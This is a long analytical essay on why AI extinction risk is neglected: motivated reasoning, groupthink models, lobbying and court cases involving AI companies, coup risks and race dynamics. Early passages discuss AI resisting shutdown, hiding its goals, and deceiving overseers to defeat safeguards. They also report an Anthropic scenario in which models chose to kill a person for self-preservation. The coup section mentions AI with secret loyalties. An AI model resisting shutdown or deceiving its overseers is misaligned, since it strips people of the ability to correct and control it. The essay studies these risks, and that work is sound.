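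A second common objection is that we can always switch a dangerous system off. Yampolskiy answers that nobody can simply turn off a computer virus, but a virus is small and runs on almost any machine, whereas the largest models need specialised chips in big data centres and so could run in relatively few places. Häggström argues more convincingly that a system can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it keeps running, so a capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to resist shutdown. It would also have a reason to hide those goals until it could resist successfully, so its operators might not see the need to shut it down in time. Even with a willing operator, a fast shutdown takes some engineering. One of McLean's interviewees pointed out that engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts.

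The broader version of this objection is that humanity will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. If five safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. But if there is also a 20% chance that the AI deceives its overseers well enough to defeat every safeguard at once, the chance of total failure rises to more than 22% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes the argument from repeated chances seriously but concludes that it gives no compelling reason to lower the priority of the risk. It is a mistake to multiply the chances together without asking whether one cause could defeat all the safeguards, though it is hard to say how likely such a cause is.

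Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that AI will have no drive for power unless somebody builds one in. He says humans want resources and influence because evolution gave them those desires, which engineers have no reason to copy. To those who worry that a robot told to fetch coffee would destroy everything in its path, he replies that people capable of building such a robot would be unlikely to leave out obvious safeguards.

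LeCun's critics say that he overlooks instrumental goals, which are steps towards other goals. A robot cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent systems with very different final goals would all tend to seek self-preservation and resources. But Häggström acknowledges that this framework is not a mathematical theorem, and it applies best to systems that plan towards lasting goals. Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's interviewees, argued that today's AI doesn't fit that description well, and that an AI which sought power might have learned to do so from humans. In a scenario invented by Anthropic, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, though researchers dispute what such results show about a model's drives.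 LeCun was wrong to rule such drives out, since the thesis is enough to show that they can appear without anyone programming them in, but how strong they will be is an open question.

A fourth objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know what people want from it. Chatbots' skill at interpreting vague requests lends this some support. The alleged error is to confuse knowing what people want with caring about it. A con artist may understand his victims well without caring about their interests. Häggström makes the same point against two philosophers who argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that killing humans to make paperclips is wrong. He replies that the AI might understand that humans think so but give their opinion no weight.

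Anyone who infers good goals from intelligence alone is confused. That charge is weaker against the critic Alexander Kruel, who attributes good behaviour to selection, arguing that developers and customers will reject systems that fail to do what people mean. Yampolskiy replies that the same selection has produced a lot of bad software. That is true, but bad software is usually a nuisance rather than a threat to humanity, so the comparison doesn't settle whether selection would let dangerous systems through.

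Finally, many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. They are wrong to treat this untested claim as obvious. It would be true if there were a fixed amount of attention and money for all of AI's problems, but concern about extinction could also increase the total. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that point this way. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after two open letters had publicised the risk of extinction. The other, an experiment, found that people became more supportive of action on AI ethics after reading about AI safety. Neither study is conclusive, and a ministry with only a few officials to spare still has to choose which problems they work on.

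Some arguments on the safety side are no better. Yampolskiy answers people who think superintelligence is almost impossible by multiplying a tiny probability by the infinite value of the universe, a method that would justify unlimited spending on any imaginable danger. He also discounts the opinions of AI researchers who don't specialise in safety. People often choose that specialism because they are already worried, so his rule excludes most of the likely sceptics. Surveys of how much AI researchers know about safety ideas are a better test of whether the critics are uninformed. Some well-informed critics have carefully thought-out reasons for believing the risk is low.

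### Motivated reasoning

An intelligent person who persists in a simple mistake may have a reason to want its conclusion to be true. Yampolskiy notes that AI researchers' careers, funding and shares depend on the unobstructed development of AI. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

Money may matter less than this suggests. In a later essay, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, Alexander argues that self-interest explains surprisingly little of politics. In 2017 the American government capped a tax deduction, and he estimates that the cap cost many well-paid professionals about 5% of their salary. They hardly protested, and the party most of them supported did not reverse the change when it regained power. He thinks people mostly adopt, sincerely and half-unconsciously, political beliefs that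 make them feel good about themselves. If he is right, an AI researcher might dismiss the risk because she doesn't want to think of her life's work as dangerous, even if she would lose no money by acknowledging the danger.

Alexander adds that selfish people have little reason to join a political struggle, just as a selfish voter has little reason to study AI risk. He makes an exception for people powerful enough to change the outcome by themselves. The head of a leading AI company may be one of them, so Alexander's argument is less reassuring about company leaders than about ordinary researchers or voters.

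Experimental evidence suggests that people resist bad news about themselves. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), describes two studies in which volunteers repeatedly received information about how they ranked on an intelligence test. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. A significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and so unrelated to the volunteers' abilities.

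Motivated reasoning lies on the border between confusion and deliberate disregard. A manager might start reading a report on a model's dangerous behaviour, find a flaw on the second page and stop. If she would stop just as readily at such a flaw in a reassuring report, she is careless. If she would forgive it there without noticing the double standard, she is engaged in motivated reasoning. But if she stops because she suspects that the remaining pages would oblige her to delay a launch, she understands enough to know what she is avoiding, so her disregard is deliberate.

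Outsiders can rarely observe what people privately believe, but they can sometimes infer it from what people do with their own money. Bénabou cites a study of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. This would have been foolish if they privately expected a crash, so they seem to have shared the optimism about housing that their business depended on.

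A motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss extinction because they have fallen into a habit of mocking science fiction, or because their politics leads them to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. He labels this speculation. His main evidence is that they seldom offer good counterarguments, but someone who finds a claim far-fetched may not bother to refute it carefully. Safety researchers have motives too. Holly Elmore told McLean that many of them had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was to do the technical work they already enjoyed.

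### How denial spreads through a group

Leake assumes that people who would share a catastrophe have every reason to foresee it. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, however, people may have a stronger motive to ignore a danger when their fates depend on one another.

In the model, a group works on a joint project, and everyone receives the same news about whether it is good or bad. Each person then decides whether to accept the news or deny it, for instance by explaining it away or putting it out of mind. Next, each decides whether to keep working on the project, and the results arrive later. While people wait, they enjoy hope or suffer dread, depending on what they believe. Each person's eventual result is

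θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × average work of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, which is positive if the project is good and may be negative if it is bad. Work is 1 for someone who continues and 0 for someone who stops. The share of a person's fate that depends on her own choice is α, and the rest depends on everyone else.

The following figures are invented. θ is +1 for a good project and −1 for a bad one, and α is 0.2. Continuing to work lowers a person's welfare by 0.1, and hope or dread counts a quarter as much as the result. Before any news arrives, the project has an 80% chance of being good. The table shows how one person fares after bad news, including her feelings while she waits.

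| | She accepts the news | She denies the news |
|---|---|---|
| The others accept it | 0 | −0.05 |
| The others deny it | −1.00 | −0.95 |

If the others accept the news, they stop working, and she can stop too without losing anything. Denying the news would gain her 0.25 in hope, but she would lose 0.1 by working and 0.2 through the damage her work does, so accepting it is better by 0.05.

If the others deny the news, they carry on, and she will lose 0.8 from their work whatever she does. If she accepts the news, dreading that loss adds 0.2, for a total of −1.00. If she denies it too, she loses 0.1 by working and a further 1 in the end, but she has some hope in the meantime. Her hope is weaker than in the first case, where she normally faced bad news and so could trust a favourable memory. Here she knows that she habitually denies bad news, so she gives the project only its original 80%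 chance. This hope is worth 0.15, which brings her total to −0.95, slightly better than if she accepts the news.

The same people can therefore settle into either realism or denial, and each state sustains itself. Denial leaves them far worse off, but no individual gains by being the first to face the truth. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It applies only when other people's denial does harm. When their misplaced optimism helps, as it may in a sports team, the truth is easier to bear and people have less reason to deny it.

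Both states are possible only if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

where q is the original chance that the project is good, and θH and θL are its values when good and bad. The left-hand side measures the temptation to deny that exists even without harm from other people's delusions. The right-hand side measures that harm. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.8. The weight people put on hope and dread must also fall within a certain range, since people who care little about such feelings face the facts and people who care a great deal deny them whatever the others do.

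A more severe danger can make people less realistic about it. It makes continuing to work by mistake more harmful, which favours realism, but it also makes everyone else's denial more frightening. Bénabou shows that the second effect can be stronger when people's fates are closely tied together, so that worse news drives a previously realistic group into denial. Warnings of extinction might have this effect on someone who thinks she can do nothing to prevent it.

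Bénabou expects collective denial to be most likely in ventures with new, complex technology, a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster, especially if the participants cannot easily leave. An AI company fits this description fairly well. He also finds that attitudes to bad news tend to spread down a hierarchy, because a manager's errors usually hurt the staff more than the staff's errors hurt the manager. If this holds in AI companies, changing the mind of one chief executive could do more for safety than training hundreds of employees to reason better.

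Better information may fail to persuade people even when the whole group would benefit from it, because those who have invested in a comforting belief will resist anyone who challenges it. Bénabou therefore recommends protecting whistle-blowers and appointing devil's advocates before any bad news arrives. People have less to gain from denying the truth when they expect it to resurface.

Bénabou's model does not show that AI companies are in denial. Everyone in the model receives clear bad news, whereas AI researchers disagree about what the evidence means. A sceptic could also accuse the AI safety community of the opposite bias. Bénabou notes that his results carry over to "defensive pessimism", in which people who especially dislike disappointment may prefer to expect the worst, though he thinks this is less common in practice.

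### Confusion that the safety field caused

Some of the confusion may be the safety field's own fault. When McLean asked his 17 experts what mistakes the field had made, nine criticised its reliance on long, abstract arguments for the risk. Alex Turner complained that researchers trusted loose analogies and did not look for ways to test their theories. An outsider who had heard only these arguments could reasonably have found them unconvincing. Yampolskiy counts people who have seen only weak arguments for the risk as confused, but much of the blame for their confusion belongs to whoever made those arguments.

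The field's vocabulary has also caused confusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms until shortly before he went to work on safety at OpenAI. "Alignment" can mean that an AI does what its developers intend or that it does what is good for humanity, and an AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned only in the first sense. Häggström wants people to stop calling extinction from AI a "long-term" risk, since many experts think it could happen within a decade. He has also grown wary of public appeals to the welfare of people living thousands of years from now. Such appeals may make listeners think the matter isn't urgent, when he could tell them instead that they and their families might die.

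Two of McLean's interviewees objected to the field's jargon, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Eight thought the field too insular. Some of them said it had dismissed AI ethicists' concerns too quickly, published too little in academic journals, or ignored what social scientists know about human values. Elmore suspected the insularity was intentional, because some members preferred to work only with like-minded people.

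Six interviewees criticised the field's public messages but disagreed about the remedy. Four thought some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views. David Krueger thought the field was too timid, and that plain statements such as "AI might take over" explain the concern clearly and attract attention. The success of ControlAI's briefings gives his view some support, since many British lawmakers signed a statement that explicitly mentioned extinction.

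These counts are a rough guide at best. McLean chose his interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion and did not raise every topic with each of them, so others may have shared a complaint that nine of the 17 brought up. All of them took the risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation that several of them criticised, was available to answer. McLean also did not interview the outsiders the field is said to have confused, so he could not check whether jargon or abstract arguments had put them off.

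Richard Ngo told McLean that the safety field raises a great deal of money, seeks influence in companies and governments, and keeps some of its work secret. Its members may have good reasons for this, but people who want power for its own sake would behave in much the same way. Clearer language would not solve this problem, because an outsider who doubts the members' motives on these grounds may already understand their arguments.

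## The view that some people set safety aside on purpose

A conflict theorist, in Alexander's sense, would ask who gains from the neglect of AI safety. Three suspicions are common. The first is that some people want AI so they can harm or dominate others. The second is that companies and investors knowingly play down the risk to avoid regulation. The third is that companies run safety programmes mainly to protect their own growth. Each suspicion needs its own evidence, since any one could be true while the others are false.

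### People who want to harm or dominate

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by their cause and timing. Someone may make it dangerous on purpose, its designers may make a mistake, something in its surroundings may corrupt it, or it may change itself. Each can happen before or after release, which gives eight pathways. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks gathered from earlier work, used this classification as the starting point for its own.

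Yampolskiy thinks the pathway familiar from films, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, is probably the least likely. He considers deliberate design the most dangerous, because a malicious designer can build in every fault that a careless one might leave by accident. Sceptics say that harmful side effects may never appear, but that objection does not apply when someone intends the harm. However, this argument is about how bad such a system could be, not how likely anyone is to build one. He also accepts that people will disagree about which systems are malevolent and which are merely better weapons.

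Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, consider what sort of person would want to do harm. They describe malevolence in terms of four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. People have these traits to different degrees, and Althaus and Baumann worry about the few at the extreme. Such people may be unusually common among leaders, since they crave power and their willingness to deceive may help them get it. They are also hard to identify, because psychologists mostly diagnose people who seek treatment or commit crimes, and a charming person with good self-control may do neither. Such a person can also lie on a personality questionnaire.

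Malevolent people tend to take more risks, so Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent leader of an advanced AI project to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. If so, malevolence would be a cause of neglect as well as a danger in itself. However, Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks, such as war and extremism, fairly weak. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. The main examples are dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and we can learn little from them about how common such people are in AI companies.

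*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, depends less on unusual personalities. It argues that AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. That check would disappear if AI replaced them and obeyed only him. The danger also grows if AI systems have secret loyalties, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones. Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

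These leaders may have ordinary reasons for wanting obedient AI. A chief executive may want engineers' work done faster, and a president may want officials to carry out his programme. Forethought suggests that leaders might think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could prevent the intention from forming. It also argues that leaders who don't know which of them would win a struggle for power have good reason to support safeguards against all of them.

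A leader who wanted to keep the option of a coup would have a motive to resist independent audits and limits on who may command government AI. He would still want some kinds of safety work, because an AI that ignored him would be useless to him. He might therefore spend heavily on making AI obedient while opposing anything that lets outsiders check whom it obeys.

Resistance to a safety measure is still poor evidence that someone wants to seize power. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay by an author with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, opposes broad restrictions on access to advanced AI partly because they could concentrate power in a few hands. People who fear a coup may therefore oppose the same restrictions as people planning one.

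### Political money and lobbying

The public record of efforts to avoid regulation is fuller. In the 2026 midterm elections, two political networks with technology industry backing spent heavily on opposite sides. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and, for some of the donors, on Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

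| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (two races undecided) | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, since many of its candidates had safe seats. Its best-known victory was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future contributed $8 million to the effort against him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Afterwards, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

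These donations show that some rich people oppose strict regulation, but not that they privately believe AI is dangerous. Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error. If he believes that, his spending may come from confusion rather than deliberate disregard. The network that wanted stricter rules also spent more than its rival, so not all political money works against safety. Public First's donors may have commercial motives too, because strict rules could suit a company that already follows similar ones.

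Lobbying over particular bills gives a better idea of what companies want. The RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, passed New York's legislature in June 2025. It required developers of the most advanced models to follow safety protocols and prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that trade groups, including NetChoice, then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Leading the Future campaigned for three months to change the bill and donated to Hochul's re-election bid.

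In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with something close to SB 53, a California law that mainly requires transparency (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Her version left out the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, according to The American Prospect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the negotiated law set fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from at least $10 million and $30 million.

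Industry lobbying probably helped weaken New York's RAISE Act, but it's hard to say how much. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul's changes went beyond what Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had sought. Tech:NYC even preferred some of the original wording to SB 53.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already softened it after lobbyists complained that early drafts had too many constraints. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, quotes critics who thought this could exempt OpenAI from important requirements. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company had not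 opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards, The Decoder reports.

In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). The protection would cover only companies that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). A merely careless company could still qualify. Anthropic opposed the bill.

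Companies already spend too little on safety because other people bear much of the harm they cause. SB 3444 would worsen this by limiting liability, which makes companies bear some of that harm themselves. OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it takes the possibility of lawsuits over such harm seriously. It doesn't show that OpenAI expects a disaster, since a company may want protection from a ruinous event it considers very unlikely.

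### Subpoenas and sworn testimony

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to some of its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them.

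One was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53. In August 2025, while the bill was still under debate, a sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with OpenAI's demand for all his private communications about the bill. The founder of another group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

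Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Encode said Musk did not fund it. OpenAI could have investigated the funding with a much narrower request, so the critics had some reason to see the subpoenas as intimidation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Subpoenas like these may discourage small groups from safety work whatever OpenAI's motive, but hostility to Musk could explain them just as well as a wish to weaken SB 53 could.

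The lawsuit also brought out private notes by OpenAI's leaders. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that in November, Brockman and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" (converting to a for-profit company) three months later, "then it was a lie". Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

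The November note is ambiguous. In the longer passage in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit. He may have been admitting to a false assurance or resolving not to give one. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reports that Brockman told the jury he had never made Musk such a commitment.

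At worst, the notes are evidence that Brockman misled a donor and wanted to be rich. They don't show that he thought a for-profit company would be less safe. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, bears more directly on safety. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that, by her account, Altman incorrectly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. If she is right, Altman misled a colleague about a safety review, which comes close to deliberate disregard. But this is one executive's account of another, and she now runs a competing company.

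Michigan Public (2026) reports that in May 2026 a unanimous advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The court therefore never decided who had been honest. Musk had his own reasons to sue. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that a victory could have hindered a competitor of his company xAI.

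### The comparison with tobacco

The tobacco industry is the standard example of companies knowingly hiding a danger. In 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers published a joint advertisement questioning the evidence and promising to support more research. In 1963, the top lawyer at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". A 1969 company memo called doubt "our product". In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson's, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

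Some of the AI industry's tactics look similar. Companies and investors lobby through trade groups, and the San Francisco Public Press accuses Leading the Future of "astroturf" campaigning, in which paid advocacy is made to look like a popular movement.

But tobacco executives publicly denied what their companies privately knew, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. AI developers also publish experiments in which their own models misbehave. Researchers could count the smokers who had died of lung cancer, but extinction from AI is a forecast, which people can honestly doubt. Tobacco executives could also protect themselves by not smoking, while AI executives could not escape human extinction.

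The comparison fits investors and trade groups better when they fight regulation without acknowledging the danger. Even then it has an important gap, because reporting on their lobbying has not uncovered anything like the 1963 letter, in which an insider privately admitted what the industry denied.

Public warnings from the heads of AI companies show that they know of the risk, so the dispute is about why they carry on. In the tobacco cases, by contrast, government lawyers had to prove that the companies knew of the danger. The warnings don't prove good faith, since a frightening product also sounds like a powerful one, and a company that admits a danger may gain more say over the rules.

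### Safety programmes as cover

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argues that safety at frontier developers is a set of shallow habits on top of an organisation that pursues power. He includes safety teams, internal policies, support for regulation and the staff's belief that they are responsible people. He thinks all of these affect what a company does as long as they require little sacrifice. But if one of them seriously threatens the company's progress towards more capable AI, he expects the company to weaken or abandon it. One of his examples is OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised.

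This can happen without anyone lying. Ruthenis allows that even the leaders may sincerely believe they are careful. Employees find justifications for each decision, and those who can't will resign or lose their jobs. Much of this is motivated reasoning rather than deliberate disregard. If he is right, replacing a cynical chief executive with a sincere one would not help much, because the successor would face the same pressures.

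His account fits Delaney and colleagues' finding that companies' safety papers favoured work that also improves products over work on control. But the finding could have other explanations, for example that control was still a young subject.

One reader replied that companies care more about time than computing power. Researchers who build more capable models hate it when a safety review delays a release, but they mind much less if safety researchers take 5% of the compute, which is a lot in absolute terms. The company gets some good publicity, and the safety researchers can do useful work. Another reader objected that safety teams that never delay a release are exactly what a company would want to protect its image.

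Both readers may be right, since research can improve a company's image and still make AI safer. The first reader also noted that a company interested only in goodwill could gain more of it by funding cancer research. He thought OpenAI lost more goodwill by breaking its computing promise than it had gained by making it. A purely calculating company would have promised less or kept its word, so Ruthenis's picture of steady power-seeking may overstate how consistent companies are.

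Ruthenis asks whether any frontier developer has done something for safety that cost it a great deal and didn't also improve its products or reputation. The main exception he could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models, which changed his mind somewhat. A reader then suggested that Anthropic was only asserting its own power over the government. But if giving in shows that a company wants money and refusing shows that it wants power, nothing the company does could count against the theory. Ruthenis avoids this problem by saying in advance what would improve his opinion of Anthropic, such as losing the partnership at great cost and remaining a frontier developer.

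Another reader suggested testing instead whether companies support laws that would make their own voluntary commitments binding. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 comes fairly close to meeting this test, since the bill would have shielded Anthropic from lawsuits too. But opposing a bill is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, and opposing this one also made Anthropic look better than OpenAI.

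### What would count as evidence of intent

Showing deliberate disregard requires evidence of what a person knew and why they rejected a safer course. Public conduct is rarely enough, because someone acting in good faith might have done the same thing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a certain executive knowingly disregards safety, and she then lobbies against a safety bill. Perhaps 90% of executives who disregard safety would do that, but so would 60% of sincere ones, who think the bill is badly written. The chance that she disregards safety rises only to 27%:

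(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

Suppose instead that a memo leaks in which she seems to admit a danger that she denies in public. If such memos leak from 20% of people who disregard safety and 1% of people who are sincere, the chance that she disregards safety rises from 20% to 83%. If no memo leaks, the chance falls only to 17%, because people who conceal things often succeed.

Private statements that contradict public ones are therefore much better evidence than lobbying or donations. So is concealment, such as hiding a bad test result, misleading a safety board or punishing an employee who reports a problem. Murati's testimony describes such conduct. Brockman's notes are also the right sort of evidence, but they concern money and corporate structure rather than safety. The subpoenas may have been intimidating, but OpenAI issued them openly.

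Private statements can also suggest that a person's concern about safety is sincere. In February 2023, Altman texted Musk that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but answered that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Although he was writing to an opponent, the message is some evidence that he meant his public warnings. He has nevertheless built a frontier AI company, so sincere fear of AI doesn't stop a person from developing it.

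As Leake argues, leaders have a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too, though a large personal gain may outweigh it. That reason doesn't apply to disasters they would expect to survive, such as a chemical attack on a distant city, or to a coup they led themselves.

### Why a few people could matter

Deliberate disregard could be rare and still do a lot of damage. Suppose that 1% of people would knowingly risk a catastrophe for personal power, and that ten people control frontier AI. If those ten are independent draws from the population, the chance that at least one would take the risk is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If such people rise to the top more often than others, as Althaus and Baumann suspect, and make up 4% of leaders, the chance is about 34%. These figures are invented, but they show that a trait can be rare in the population and still be fairly likely to appear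 in a small group of powerful people.

Laws are also easier to block than to pass. An American federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 of the 100 senators can stop it. Donors who oppose a law therefore have to win over fewer politicians than donors who support it.

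The removal test is less conclusive here. Removing one person's willingness to disregard safety would help a lot if most people in the same position would act differently, but much less if a conscientious successor with the same investors and rivals felt obliged to make the same decisions.

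## The view that competition overrides concern

A conscientious chief executive might feel obliged to cut corners because a less careful rival would otherwise overtake her. On this view, the people who run AI companies can take the risk seriously and still spend too little on safety.

### Harm to others and the cost of delay

A market failure occurs when companies that sensibly pursue their own interests produce a bad result for society. Bengio and colleagues describe two that discourage spending on AI safety.

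AI systems can harm third parties. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, she suffers, and the company that built the system may pay nothing. Companies have especially little reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Lawsuits could make them pay, but developers, the businesses that build on their models and the users all share responsibility, and it is unclear how well existing liability law can handle shared responsibility.

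A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar problem if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

Some invented figures show how the two failures combine. Suppose an AI company could lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point by running three more months of tests. The tests would be worth $10 billion to society. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, say $100 billion, so the tests are worth only $1 billion to it. It runs them if its rivals also wait, because the delay then costs it $0.5 billion in postponed sales. If its rivals go ahead, it also loses customers, which raises the cost to $3 billion, and it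 skips the tests.

Ending the competition would solve only part of the problem. Even without rivals, the company would refuse tests that cost it $2 billion, although they would be worth more than that to society.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) isolates the effect of competition in a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

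In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. They call e enmity, and it measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A disaster harms the team that causes it as much as its rivals, so a team's reason for cutting corners is never that the harm will fall on somebody else.

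Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the trailing team stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the trailing team. It can therefore expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins, and can expect almost s − d. Overtaking pays only if

s − d > s(1 − e), or in other words s > d / e

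The leader can therefore set its safety level at d/e, or choose total safety if d/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table shows what the trailing team can expect when d = 0.2 and e = 0.5.

| Leader's safety | Trailing team stays behind | Trailing team overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both teams might begin with total safety, a level of 1. The trailing team cuts its safety to get ahead, the leader cuts its own to regain the lead, and they continue until the leader's safety is 0.4 and the trailing team would gain nothing by cutting further. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If losing matters less to the teams, so that e = 0.2, the trailing team has an expected payoff of 0.8 whether or not it overtakes a totally safe leader. The leader can then keep its safety at 1.

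The race leaves both teams worse off than if both had kept to total safety. With e = 0.5, the leader can expect 0.4 and the trailing team 0.2, instead of 1 and 0.5. But a promise to keep to total safety would not hold by itself, because the trailing team could expect almost 0.8 by breaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues study larger races by drawing each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability matter more than differences in caution, and the risk is lower. When µ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions at all. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas for µ = 2 and e = 1.

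| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

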